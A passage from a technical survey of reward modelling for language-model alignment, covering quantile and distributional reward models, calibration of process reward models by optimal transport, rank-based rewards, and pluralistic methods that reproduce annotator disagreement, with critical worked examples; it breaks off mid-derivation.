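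Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, used this loss to build the Quantile Reward Model (QRM). It takes features from a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 reward model and predicts 19 quantiles, from 0.05 to 0.95, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness and truthfulness. The training data contain numerical scores for these attributes. A second network reads the prompt and gives each attribute $m$ a weight $g_m$, and the combined quantiles are

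$$Q(\tau) = \sum_m g_m\,Q_m(\tau)$$

Averaging quantiles does not produce a mixture distribution, although Dorka calls the result one. If one attribute's predicted scores are all 0, another's are all 1 and the weights are equal, a mixture has half its probability at 0 and half at 1, while averaging the quantiles puts all of it at 0.5. The combined distribution can therefore show spread within an attribute but does not show conflict between attributes.

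On RewardBench, QRM scored 91.2. ArmoRM, which predicts a single score for each of a similar set of attributes, scored 90.8, and the Bradley-Terry model that supplied QRM's features scored 83.6. Most of QRM's gain over Bradley-Terry therefore seems to come from the attribute scores, and little from the quantiles.

Dorka also trained two policies by reinforcement learning, one on QRM's mean reward and one on the average of $-e^{-\lambda r}$, which penalises low rewards heavily. The second, risk-averse policy had higher predicted quantiles at levels 0.05 to 0.25 and a similar mean. Those predictions came from QRM itself, and the experiments did not test their coverage, so it is unclear whether the policy gave fewer bad answers.

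### Predicting success partway through a solution

A process reward model (PRM) scores an unfinished solution after each reasoning step. Developers often interpret this score as the probability $p$ that a language model continuing from that point will reach a correct final answer. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) treats $p$ as the future reward to predict.

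The probability $p$ depends on which model continues the solution. Some models may easily finish a calculation that others can't, but the PRM receives only the text. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald et al., 2025) found that even leading PRMs often overestimate $p$, particularly for weaker models and harder problems.

Both teams obtain training targets by having the language model continue each partial solution several times and recording the share of correct answers. Ma and colleagues report using eight continuations at each stage. With eight continuations, a partial solution whose true success rate is 10% has a 43% chance of producing no correct answer, so the targets are noisy, especially near zero.

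Partial solutions that look alike to the PRM can have different success rates, so a single number cannot capture the range of $p$. Park and colleagues replaced the PRM's output layer with one that predicts several quantiles of $p$, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% levels, and trained it with the pinball loss. However, developers must choose the levels before training, and the separately predicted quantiles can cross. For example, a model might put the 0.7-quantile at 0.60 and the 0.8-quantile at 0.55, which is impossible for a real distribution.

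### Quantiles that cannot cross

Ma and colleagues learn the whole quantile function as an optimal transport map. The map's target is the distribution of observed success rates given the PRM's hidden state $h$, its internal representation of the problem and the steps so far. In one dimension, optimal transport preserves order, so the map from the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$ to the target sends each level $\tau$ to the target's $\tau$-quantile.

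For squared-distance costs, such a map is the slope of a convex function:

$$Q(\tau\mid h) = \frac{\partial}{\partial\tau}\,g(\tau,h)$$

The slope of a convex function never falls as $\tau$ rises, so quantiles cannot cross, whatever values the parameters take. Ma and colleagues make $g$ a neural network that is convex in $\tau$ but can depend on $h$ in any way. They adapt this design from an earlier method for conditional optimal transport.

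Training uses the dual form of the transport problem. In the warehouse example, the dual problem is to find the most a rival haulier could earn by charging one price for each collection and another for each delivery, without exceeding the original cost on any route. This maximum equals the minimum transport cost. Ma and colleagues represent the two sets of prices with $g$ and a second network, and update the two networks alternately.

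The paper's description seems to omit a step. The map is the quantile function only if the starting distribution is uniform, but the paper says it consists of the PRM's raw scores. A hidden state normally has only one raw score, and a map cannot send a single point to a range of values.

Sorting the predictions from quantile regression would also be a simpler way to prevent crossing, and interpolation would fill in the missing levels. The case for the transport method therefore depends on whether it predicts more accurately.

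### Changes in calibration error

The Brier score is the average squared difference between predicted and observed success. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions of similar size and compares each group's average prediction with its success rate:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{average prediction}_b - \text{success rate}_b\,\big|$$

Here $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall in group $b$. A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful predictions. As Park and colleagues point out, a model that always predicts the dataset's average success rate has an ECE of zero, although it cannot distinguish easy problems from hard ones.

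Ma and colleagues trained their maps on problems from MATH500, a set of mathematics questions, and also tested them on harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table shows their results averaged over the six language models that wrote the solutions. QR is quantile regression and OT is the transport method. Lower values are better.

| PRM and test problems | Brier, raw | Brier, QR | Brier, OT | ECE, raw | ECE, QR | ECE, OT |
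|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM, MATH500 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Qwen PRM, AIME | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| ReasonEval, AIME | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Math-Shepherd, AIME | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

With the Qwen PRM, the transport method did best on both MATH500 and AIME. The MATH500 figures include training data, so AIME is the better test. The method's ECE on AIME was still 0.32, meaning its predictions were off by 32 percentage points on average. Llama-3.2-1B improved the most, with its Brier score falling from 0.45 to 0.02. That model hardly ever solves an AIME problem, so always predicting failure would also have scored well.

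The comparison between the two calibration methods is slightly uneven because, for these measures, Ma and colleagues used the mean of the transport method's distribution but the median from quantile regression. The Brier score favours the mean. If 60% of similar partial solutions always fail and 40% always succeed, predicting the median of 0 gives a Brier score of 0.40, while predicting the mean of 0.4 gives 0.24.

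The pinball loss avoids this problem because it scores the same 11 quantiles for both methods. With the Qwen PRM on AIME, it averaged 0.13 for transport and 0.20 for quantile regression, which is better evidence for the transport method.

Both methods made Math-Shepherd's calibration on AIME worse. Its raw scores were already closer to the true success rates, and a map fitted to easier problems probably overestimates success on harder ones. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to such shifts and cannot fix a PRM with unreliable signals.

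### Deciding how many solutions to sample

A common way to improve answers is best-of-$N$ sampling: a language model writes $N$ solutions and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Calibration cannot improve this choice by itself, since rescaling the scores in an order-preserving way leaves the same solution on top. It can help to choose $N$. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then reaching at least one success with probability $C$ takes about

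$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

attempts. For $C=0.9$, a problem with $p=0.5$ needs 4 attempts and one with $p=0.1$ needs 22. If a PRM reports 0.5 when the truth is 0.1, the system stops after 4 attempts and has only a 34% chance of having found a correct solution.

Park and colleagues guard against this by using a low quantile of $p$ in the formula. Ma and colleagues instead average the chance of success over the whole predicted distribution of $p$ and choose the smallest $N$ for which this average reaches $C$. If $p$ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, using its mean of 0.5 gives 4 attempts. Averaging the chance of success over the two cases gives 16, because 4 attempts are too few when $p$ is 0.1.

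In tests with up to 64 samples per question, the raw scores gave almost the same budget for every target $C$, and accuracy hardly changed. With transport calibration, the budget covered most of the available range, and accuracy rose as the budget increased. Two of the stronger models came close to their best MATH500 accuracy with about a tenth of the maximum budget.

This shows that calibrated scores make the target $C$ usable as a control. It doesn't show how much adaptive budgets save, because more samples usually help and the plots don't include a baseline with a fixed number of samples per question. The final choice among the solutions still relied on the raw scores.

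### An answer's rank under the reference policy

Rewards can be made comparable across prompts without predicting any outcome. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, replace each reward by the answer's win rate against the reference policy's answers to the same prompt:

$$C(x,y) = P\big(r(x,z) < r(x,y)\big) + \tfrac12 P\big(r(x,z) = r(x,y)\big), \qquad z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)$$

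To estimate an answer's rank reward, one samples several reference answers to the same prompt, scores them and computes the fraction that the answer beats. Suppose four reference answers to one prompt have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 7. A new answer with a reward of 4 beats three of them, so its rank reward is 0.75. On another prompt, the reference answers have rewards of 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3, and a new answer has a reward of 5.15. Its raw reward is higher than the first answer's, but its rank reward is only 0.5 because it beats two of the four.

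Any increasing transformation of the raw rewards leaves these ranks unchanged. If ties are negligible, the ranks of the reference policy's own answers are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 on every prompt. The sum $Z(x)$ in the exact solution for the optimal policy, which normally cannot be computed, is then the same everywhere:

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)$$

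For $\beta=0.1$, this is about 2,203. Compared with the reference policy, the optimal policy makes the very best answers ten times as likely and a median answer about one-fifteenth as likely, while an answer at the 77th percentile keeps its probability. On every prompt, the reward model scores the optimal policy's answer above the reference policy's 90% of the time. Outlying rewards can no longer dominate, but training also changes the policy just as much on prompts where the answers barely differ in quality.

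The transform also discards the size of a majority. Suppose a prompt has two answers, equally likely under the reference policy, and people split 51–49 between them. The majority's answer gets a rank reward of 0.75 and the other gets 0.25, as they would after a 99–1 split. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy then gives the majority's answer 99.3% of the time, compared with 59.9% under the Bradley-Terry reward. Rank rewards can therefore make preference collapse much worse when a population is divided.

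Balashankar and colleagues used 100 reference answers per prompt, which took about 29% of total training time. Their error bound guarantees, with 95% probability, that every estimated rank for a prompt is within 0.14 of its true value. At $\beta=0.1$, an error of 0.14 would change an answer's optimal probability by a factor of about four.

The experiments trained small PaLM-2 models on two dialogue tasks, helpfulness and harmlessness, and on summarisation. For the same drift from the reference policy, rank rewards gave higher win rates than the alternatives on the dialogue tasks and similar ones on summarisation. Win rates were measured with a larger reward model that matches human preferences about 77% of the time.

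They also report that calibrated reward models resist misleading cues better. In the helpfulness test, they added "Sure" to the start of preferred answers during training and to the start of the other answers during testing. The calibrated models remained more accurate. But ranking against a fixed set of answers cannot reverse the order of two answers to the same prompt, so this result must come from some other difference between the models.

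### Training with rank rewards

InfAlign's main purpose is to train a policy for how people will use it. If a system will sample four answers and keep the best, the quality of the best answer matters more than the average quality. Balashankar and colleagues therefore transform the rank $u$ into $e^{10u}$, which emphasises the top ranks. For safety, they assume that an attacker will keep the worst of several answers, and use $-e^{-10u}$ to emphasise the bottom ranks. With four samples, win rates were up to 3% higher for helpfulness, 8% for summarisation and 5% for harmlessness than with the best alternative. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) extends the idea to other procedures, such as majority voting over sampled answers.

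Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use the known value of $Z$ to simplify training. DPO has to compare two answers because $Z(x)$ is unknown and cancels only in a difference. Their method, QRPO, can instead learn from one answer at a time by minimising

$$\Big(C(x,y) - \beta\log Z - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^2$$

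They calculate that estimating $Z(x)$ from raw rewards would take about $10^{40}$ samples if the rewards were normally distributed and $\beta$ was 0.1.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback with QRPO had a length-controlled win rate of 49.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 39.4% for DPO and 47.0% for SimPO, a pairwise method that corrects for length. With Mistral-7B, all three methods scored 38.8%. On LeetCode programming problems, QRPO passed 32.7% of tests and DPO passed 30.2%.

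Accurate ranks may not explain these results, since the best chat models used only three reference answers per prompt on UltraFeedback and one on Magpie-Air. With one reference answer, the estimated rank is 1 if the training answer is at least as good as the reference and 0 otherwise. However, more reference answers helped when QRPO trained on the reference policy's own answers, particularly at $\beta=0.1$. *Apertus* (2025) used QRPO with ten reference answers per prompt to train an open language model.

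Rank rewards also discard potentially useful information about how hard a prompt is. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) consider policies that get $k$ attempts at a problem with a checkable answer. They prove that maximising the chance of at least one success is equivalent to ordinary training with the reward multiplied by $k(1-p^*)^{k-1}$, where $p^*$ is the optimal policy's success rate. For $k=4$, the multiplier is 2.9 if $p^*$ is 0.1 and 0.004 if $p^*$ is 0.9, so training concentrates on hard problems.

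Replacing graded rewards with their ranks gives an explicit solution. But every prompt then has the same distribution of rewards under the reference policy, so the optimal policy moves equally far from the reference policy on easy and hard prompts.

### Margins from a transport plan

Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, use transport to change how a reward model learns from preference pairs. They subtract a margin $\mu_i$ from the chosen answer's lead in each pair:

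$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^w) - r(x_i,y_i^l) - \mu_i\big)$$

A larger margin keeps the gradient strong until the lead is larger. They want large margins for hard pairs, in which the answers are similar in meaning and the model gives them similar rewards. The cost between chosen answer $i$ and rejected answer $j$ is therefore

$$C_{ij} = \tfrac12 S_{ij} + \tfrac12\big(1-\sigma(r_i^w - r_j^l)\big)$$

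where $S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the model's internal representations of the two answers. For each batch, the method computes an entropy-smoothed transport plan $T$ between all the chosen and all the rejected answers, and sets $\mu_i = \sum_j T_{ij}C_{ij}$.

This design conflicts with its aim because the plan minimises the same cost that marks a pair as hard, so it avoids hard matches. Suppose a batch has two pairs, and the cost between the chosen and rejected answers is 0.8 in the first pair and 0.6 in the second. The cost is 0.3 between the first chosen answer and the second rejected answer, and 0.4 between the second chosen answer and the first rejected answer. The exact plan matches across the pairs and gives margins of 0.15 and 0.20. The first pair, which is harder, gets the smaller margin, and neither pair's own cost affects the result. Smoothing changes these figures only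 slightly.

The margins also seem too small to matter. Each row of the plan sums to $1/N$ for a batch of $N$ pairs, and no cost exceeds 1, so with the paper's listed batch size of 128, no margin can be above 0.008. A simpler version called PointMargin adds up the costs without a plan, so its margins could be as high as 128. Both versions learned faster than the baselines, which suggests that the code scales the margins in a way the paper does not describe.

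APLOT does not calibrate rewards in any of the senses above. With enough labels, a Bradley-Terry model correctly predicts a 60–40 split, but subtracting a margin of 1 from the reward difference for every label would make it predict about 68% for the majority's answer. Margins change how strongly each pair affects training, and the example gives reason to doubt that APLOT gives most weight to hard pairs. Li and colleagues measure ranking accuracy and the quality of the resulting policies, not calibration error.

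Their accuracy results are good. The table shows reward models built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and trained on 40,000 preference pairs. The third row gives the best result on each test among methods that add a second training objective, such as text prediction.

| Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
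| Bradley-Terry, fixed margin of 1 | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 66.1 |
| Bradley-Terry with a second objective | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 70.8 |
| APLOT | 73.8 | 81.3 | 75.2 | 74.1 |

Li and colleagues took the baseline figures from an earlier paper, so differences in training could explain part of the gap. Results with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were more mixed. When trained with APLOT on the Skywork preference data, it scored 92.1 on RewardBench, slightly below the existing Skywork reward model's 92.5. Continuing to train the Skywork model with APLOT raised its score to 94.4, but Li and colleagues did not run a control with the ordinary loss, so some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than from APLOT's loss.

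## Sets of reward functions that reproduce disagreement

Distributional Preference Learning, in its original form, predicts a separate spread of judgments for each answer. It can represent people being divided over answer A and over answer B, but not whether those who like A are the ones who dislike B. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead learn a distribution over several reward functions, each of which ranks all the answers to every prompt, as one person might. Training compares how the reward functions divide over each pair of answers with how annotators divide over that pair.

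### Calibration on every pair

Take $k$ reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ that sum to 1. Each function votes for whichever answer it scores higher, so the weighted share of votes for $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

$$\hat p = \sum_{j\,:\;r_j(x,y_1)\,>\,r_j(x,y_2)} \alpha_j$$

where the sum covers only the functions that score $y_1$ higher. Let $p^*(x,y_1,y_2)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y_1$. The set is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if

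$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p^*)^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

on average over prompts and pairs of answers from the starting policy.

Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B. A single reward function scores one answer higher than the other, so its predicted share of people who prefer A is either 1 or 0, and its squared error is at least $0.4^2 = 0.16$. Two reward functions match the split exactly if the one that scores A higher has weight 0.6 and the one that scores B higher has weight 0.4.

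This example treats a reward as an all-or-nothing vote. The Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between two rewards into a probability, so a single reward function can also predict 60% here. With three answers, a single reward function may fail to reproduce every split, as in the earlier Borda example, where A beats B and C by 60–40 each and B beats C by 90–10. Three reward functions reproduce all three splits if they rank the answers A > B > C (weight 0.5), A > C > B (weight 0.1) and B > C > A (weight 0.4).

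### The size of the set

For $m$ answers to one prompt, Carathéodory's theorem guarantees an exact set of at most $m(m-1)/2+1$ reward functions, or 11 for five answers. However, Halpern and colleagues prove that finding an exact set is NP-hard, even when every split is known precisely, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP.

The proof relies on some tables of splits being impossible. For example, 90% of people can't prefer A to B while 90% prefer B to C and 90% prefer C to A, because any one ranking agrees with at most two of these preferences. An efficient algorithm for finding exact sets would also test whether a table is possible. Repeating that test would solve the NP-hard problem of ordering the points of a network so that as few arrows as possible run backwards.

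A small set of reward functions can approximately reproduce annotators' disagreement. Suppose we pick $k$ annotators at random and give their reward functions equal weight. On a pair of answers where a fraction $p^*$ of annotators prefer the first, the expected squared error is $p^*(1-p^*)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Some choice of annotators must do at least as well as the average, so $1/(4\varepsilon)$ functions, rounded up, are enough for a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ across pairs. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a typical error of 10 percentage points, 25 functions are enough, however many prompts, answers or annotators there are.

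The argument assumes every annotator has fixed preferences that some reward function can represent. It also gives no way to find the set, since nobody observes an annotator's complete reward function.

### The cost of removing outliers

A calibrated set could include a reward function that most people would find objectionable. Halpern and colleagues define a function's disagreement score $\Phi$ as the chance that it and a random annotator choose differently on a random pair. Let $\Phi_{\min}$ be the lowest score that any reward function can achieve. For an $\varepsilon$-calibrated set and any constant $c \ge 2$, functions with

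$$\Phi > c\,\Phi_{\min} + (c+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

hold at most $1/(c-1)$ of the weight. A developer can remove all of them and rescale the remaining weights, and the error will be at most $\big(\sqrt\varepsilon + 1/(c-1)\big)^2$.

Such an outlier may represent a real minority. Suppose 90% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 10% rank them C, B, A. Two reward functions, one for each ranking, with weights 0.9 and 0.1 are perfectly calibrated, and their disagreement scores are 0.1 and 0.9. With $c = 5$, the threshold is 0.5, so the minority's function is an outlier. Removing it raises the error only from 0 to 0.01, but the set then no longer represents the preferences of 10% of people.

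When people disagree a lot, the theorem guarantees very little. In MultiPref, the majority's answer gets 63% of the votes on average, so $\Phi_{\min}$ is at least 0.37. The threshold therefore exceeds the highest possible score, 1, when $c$ is above about 2.7. At $c \approx 2.7$, the theorem still allows outliers to hold 59% of the weight.

### Learning from a few votes

With only a few annotators per pair, the observed split can differ from the true one by chance. If $n$ people label each pair, the expected measured error is the true calibration error plus the average of $p^*(1-p^*)/n$. For a 60–40 split and four annotators, the extra term is 0.06, so even a perfect set has an expected measured error of 0.06. The term is the same for every set, so minimising the measured error is still a sound way to look for the best set.

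Halpern and colleagues also bound how far the measured error on $N$ pairs can be from its expected value. Ignoring logarithms, the bound shrinks like $\sqrt{kd/N}$, where $d$ measures how flexibly one reward function can order pairs. The constants are so large that, for eight linear reward functions on a 4,096-dimensional embedding, the bound is informative only with well over 7 million pairs. The largest dataset in their experiments has about 263,000. The theorem therefore shows how data requirements grow with the number of functions, but it gives no useful guarantee for the sets they trained.

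### Training one function at a time

Optimising all the functions and weights together would be too expensive, so Halpern and colleagues use a heuristic called forward stagewise additive modelling. They fit the first reward model to the observed vote shares $p$ by minimising the squared difference between $p$ and $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$. Then, for each pair, they compute the residual $e = p - \hat p$ and train another reward model by minimising

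$$\big(e - \sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))\big)^2$$

The logistic function replaces the vote because a vote has no useful gradient. Each round adds a new model, which requires one more fine-tuning run, and then refits all the weights to minimise the error on the training data. The rounds continue for a fixed number of times or until the validation error stops falling.

On a 60–40 split, the first model learns to predict 0.6, so it votes for A. A's vote share is then 1, which leaves a residual of −0.4. The logistic function can't go below 0, so the next model gets closest by voting strongly for B. Choosing the weights again gives the first model 0.6 and the second 0.4.

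The formula depends on which answer comes first. If the data list B before A, the residual is +0.4, and the loss pushes the probability of preferring B towards 0.4, which is another vote for A. Training on both orders of every pair would remove this dependence, because the two targets would average to $0.5 + e$, or 0.1 for A. The paper does not say whether the experiments used both orders.

### Results on four datasets

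Halpern and colleagues trained sets of up to eight reward models, based on Llama-3-8B, on data with several judgments per pair.

| Dataset | Pairs | Judges | Judges per pair | Average share for the majority's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | crowdworkers and experts | 4 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | other reward models | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | people | 3.5 | 74% |
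| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | people | 7.6 | 84% |

They compared each set with the best possible deterministic reward, a hypothetical model that picks the majority's answer on every held-out pair. On all four datasets, two to four functions were enough to get a lower calibration error than this model, and the gains levelled off at around six.

This benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds. If a share $m$ of annotators choose the majority's answer, always picking that answer has a squared error of $(1-m)^2$, while predicting a 50–50 split has an error of $(m-\tfrac12)^2$. The first error minus the second is $\tfrac34 - m$, so predicting 50–50 for every pair beats the best deterministic reward whenever the average majority share is below 75%. Going by the averages in the table, its squared error would be lower by 0.12 on MultiPref and 0.01 on HelpSteer2. Two reward functions with opposite rankings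 and equal weights would make this prediction without learning anything about people's preferences.

On PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR, always predicting a 50–50 split would do worse than the set of reward functions by 0.01 and 0.09, so these results are better evidence of learning. Only Reddit TL;DR has human judges, and it is the smallest dataset. The experiments don't compare the set with a single Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares, which would be a harder test. Halpern and colleagues treat a single reward as deterministic because the policy trained on it depends mostly on how it orders the answers. That is reasonable when the KL penalty is weak, but it doesn't settle whether several functions predict the splits better than one.

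To measure diversity, they generated 100 answers to each of 50 new prompts and ranked them with every reward model in a set. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. It ranged from −0.33 to 0.69 between models trained on MultiPref, and from 0.22 to 0.50 between those trained on Reddit TL;DR. The models clearly rank answers differently, but weak models fitted to noise might do so too. A control with models that differed only in random seed would have helped rule this out.

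The answers seem to differ more in style than in opinion. On the question of whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five models of one set each ranked a cautious, neutral answer highest, and these answers differed mainly in length and emphasis. Halpern and colleagues used the top-ranked answers in place of output from fine-tuned policies, which they did not train.

### Three ways to use the policies

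In a full system, developers would fine-tune one policy for each reward function. The system could then query every policy and either show the answers side by side or merge them into a consensus statement. Halpern and colleagues suggest this for advice, policy deliberation and brainstorming. A plain list of answers doesn't show the weights, so a view with 2% of the weight takes up as much space as one with 60%.

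The system could also choose the policy that best matches a user's stated preference. Training without annotator identities makes this harder because the reward functions come without descriptions, so someone has to read each policy's answers to work out which preferences it reflects.

Finally, the system could pick a policy at random for each request, with probabilities equal to the weights. In the 60–40 example, suppose the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, and each reward function scores one answer a point above the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, each policy gives its higher-scoring answer more than 99.99% of the time, so users see A 60% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, each policy gives that answer only 73% of the time, and A's share falls to 54.6%. A weak penalty therefore helps a set of policies reproduce the split, even though it makes a single policy collapse onto the majority's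 answer.

Halpern and colleagues recommend sampling mainly for creative work and recommendations. On highly contested or sensitive questions, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than mirroring the population.

### What annotator identities add

Other methods use a record of who made each judgment. *PAL* (2024) objects to designers choosing the dimensions of disagreement in advance, such as helpfulness against harmlessness. It learns a few shared prototypes from the data and describes each person as a mixture of them. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a related method called LoRe to model potential members of a jury. LoRe gives annotator $n$ the reward

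$$r_n(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_{nk}\,v_k(x,y)$$

and fits the shared functions $v_k$ and the personal weights $w_{nk}$ together with a Bradley-Terry loss. Here the weights describe one person's blend of values, whereas $\alpha_j$ in a calibrated set is a share of the population's votes. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, group annotators with similar preferences and train one reward model per group, which improved win rates.

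Recording who made each comparison links a person's choices across different pairs. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) consider a population split evenly between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A. The pooled comparisons split evenly on every pair, so they don't show that B is a compromise. Each half gives its first, second and third choices rewards of 1, ½ and 0. If each comparison carries a group label, a developer can learn both sets of rewards and choose B, which gives everyone ½. Alternating between A and C would also give each group an average reward of ½, but each would get its least favourite answer half the time.

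Annotator identities can also be used to separate disagreement from differences in how people use a rating scale. *PEBS* (2026) estimates an offset and a stretch for each person's use of a 0–100 scale and corrects for them. It pulls these estimates towards the group's to limit noise.

*Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) tests a version of its method that pairs ensemble members with individual annotators. The benefit depends on having enough judgments from each person. By one measure, this version matched the distribution of labels best on two datasets where each annotator had labelled many examples. It did worse on a dataset with 670 annotators, where each member had little data to learn from, and on one with only three annotators, where the ensemble was too small.

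### Hidden types without identities

In a mixture of reward models, each comparison comes from one of several hidden types of people. If each type follows a Bradley-Terry model, the predicted share of people who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sum_j \alpha_j\,\sigma(r_j(x,y_1)-r_j(x,y_2))$, where $\alpha_j$ is the weight of type $j$ and $r_j$ is its reward function. Pairwise calibration replaces the logistic function with a definite vote for the response with the higher reward, without assuming that the types exist.

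Fitting a mixture does not guarantee finding the true types. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) reports a proof that mixtures of Bradley-Terry models are not identifiable in general. Simulations in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) still recovered the true parameters in most settings, but failed when noise dominated or when there were many types with highly correlated scores. The second failure seems likely to matter for human opinions, since people who disagree about some questions usually agree about many others.

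Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, train on anonymous data but ask each new user a few questions. Their method represents each option as a vector, subtracts the rejected vector from the chosen one in every comparison, and finds the main directions in which these differences vary. The new user's answers determine the weight of each direction. In simulated driving and robot-control tasks, the method predicted preferences more accurately than Variational Preference Learning, which needs annotator identities. It adapts to individuals but doesn't estimate how common each preference is.

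### Viewpoints that nobody holds

A calibrated set of reward functions need not correspond to any real group, since anonymous comparisons cannot determine which preferences occur together in the same person. Suppose half of all people prefer answers that favour higher taxes, and the same half prefer answers that favour more immigration. A set of two functions is still perfectly calibrated if one favours higher taxes and less immigration and the other favours the reverse, because each question splits 50–50. Yet the policy trained on either function would express a combination of views that nobody holds.

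Halpern and colleagues accept that they cannot recover the true distribution, so they aim only for a set of reward functions that matches how people split on each pairwise comparison. They doubt that fixed groups are a better target, because preferences change with context, people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and narrow groups may provide too little data. They favour small sets partly because extreme personalisation could reinforce biases and create echo chambers.

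This reply works well when the system samples a policy for each request and there are only two answers, since only the shares matter. With three answers, different calibrated sets can produce different behaviour. For the same evenly split population, a set with the rankings B, A, C and C, A, B is also perfectly calibrated, but sampling from it gives B half the time, although nobody in the population ranks B first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that matching pairs does not ensure the right shares of first choices, and say that ensuring them would require richer data, such as full rankings.

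The reply is weakest when a user chooses one policy for many questions, because the policy's combination of views then matters. Developers who want to offer policies as the viewpoints of real people need some record of which judgments came from the same person.

### From reward functions to policies

*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) points out that some users' reward models are harder to optimise than others, so the users with harder models can be poorly served even when those models are accurate. Its method, CurriPO, trains on easier rewards first and branches from them to harder ones. A calibrated set of reward functions could have the same problem if the policy for a minority's reward function learned less well than the others.

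Training and storing a policy for every reward is also expensive. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, look for a small portfolio of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for any weighting of $d$ known rewards, such as helpfulness and conciseness. Their algorithm, PALM, trains a new policy only when the existing ones can't be shown to cover some weighting, and then removes redundant policies. The portfolio has at most

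$$d\left(2 + \frac{6}{\mu}\log\frac1\alpha\right)^{d-1}$$

policies, where smaller values of $\mu$ and $\alpha$ mean tighter error limits. For three rewards, $\mu = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, this is about 232,000, so the bound is far too loose to guide a budget. In experiments, PALM's portfolios generally came closer to the optimum than portfolios of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weightings. They cover possible preferences without recording how many people hold each one, so sampling from a portfolio in proportion to a population would require separate data on those shares.

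## Policies that answer in proportion to preferences

A developer can avoid training and storing several policies by changing the objective of a single one so that its answers to a prompt occur about as often as people prefer them. Training then compares the policy's distribution over answers with a target distribution. The methods differ mainly in the target, because "in proportion to preferences" can mean several things.

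### Three answers with strengths 5, 3 and 2

Suppose a Bradley-Terry model exactly fits people's choices among answers A, B and C, with strengths $e^{r}$ of 5, 3 and 2. Then 62.5% of people prefer A to B, 71.4% prefer A to C, and 60% prefer B to C. The reference policy gives each answer the same probability.

| Distribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training with $\beta=0.1$ | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
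| Share of the total strength | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Share of the chosen answers, if every pair is equally common | 44.6% | 32.5% | 22.9% |
| In proportion to each answer's worst head-to-head result | 48.6% | 29.2% | 22.2% |

Standard training raises the strengths to the tenth power, which is the sharpening described earlier. The other three rows are reasonable readings of "proportional". The second is how often people would pick each answer if shown all three at once, according to the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to choices among more than two options. The third is how often each answer wins in a dataset of pairs. The fourth is a hedge against not knowing which answer people like best.

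### An entropy term in place of the KL penalty

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, derive the penalty that leads to the second row, a property they call preference matching. They start with an unknown function $R$ of an answer's probability. For one prompt with $k$ possible answers, the policy maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\pi_i\big(r_i + R(\pi_i)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i\pi_i=1$$

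At the optimum, $r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i)$ must have the same value for every answer. The target is $\pi_i = e^{r_i}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of the strengths, so $r_i = \log\pi_i + \log Z$. Substituting this shows that the derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$ must be $-\log\pi$ plus a constant. Integrating gives

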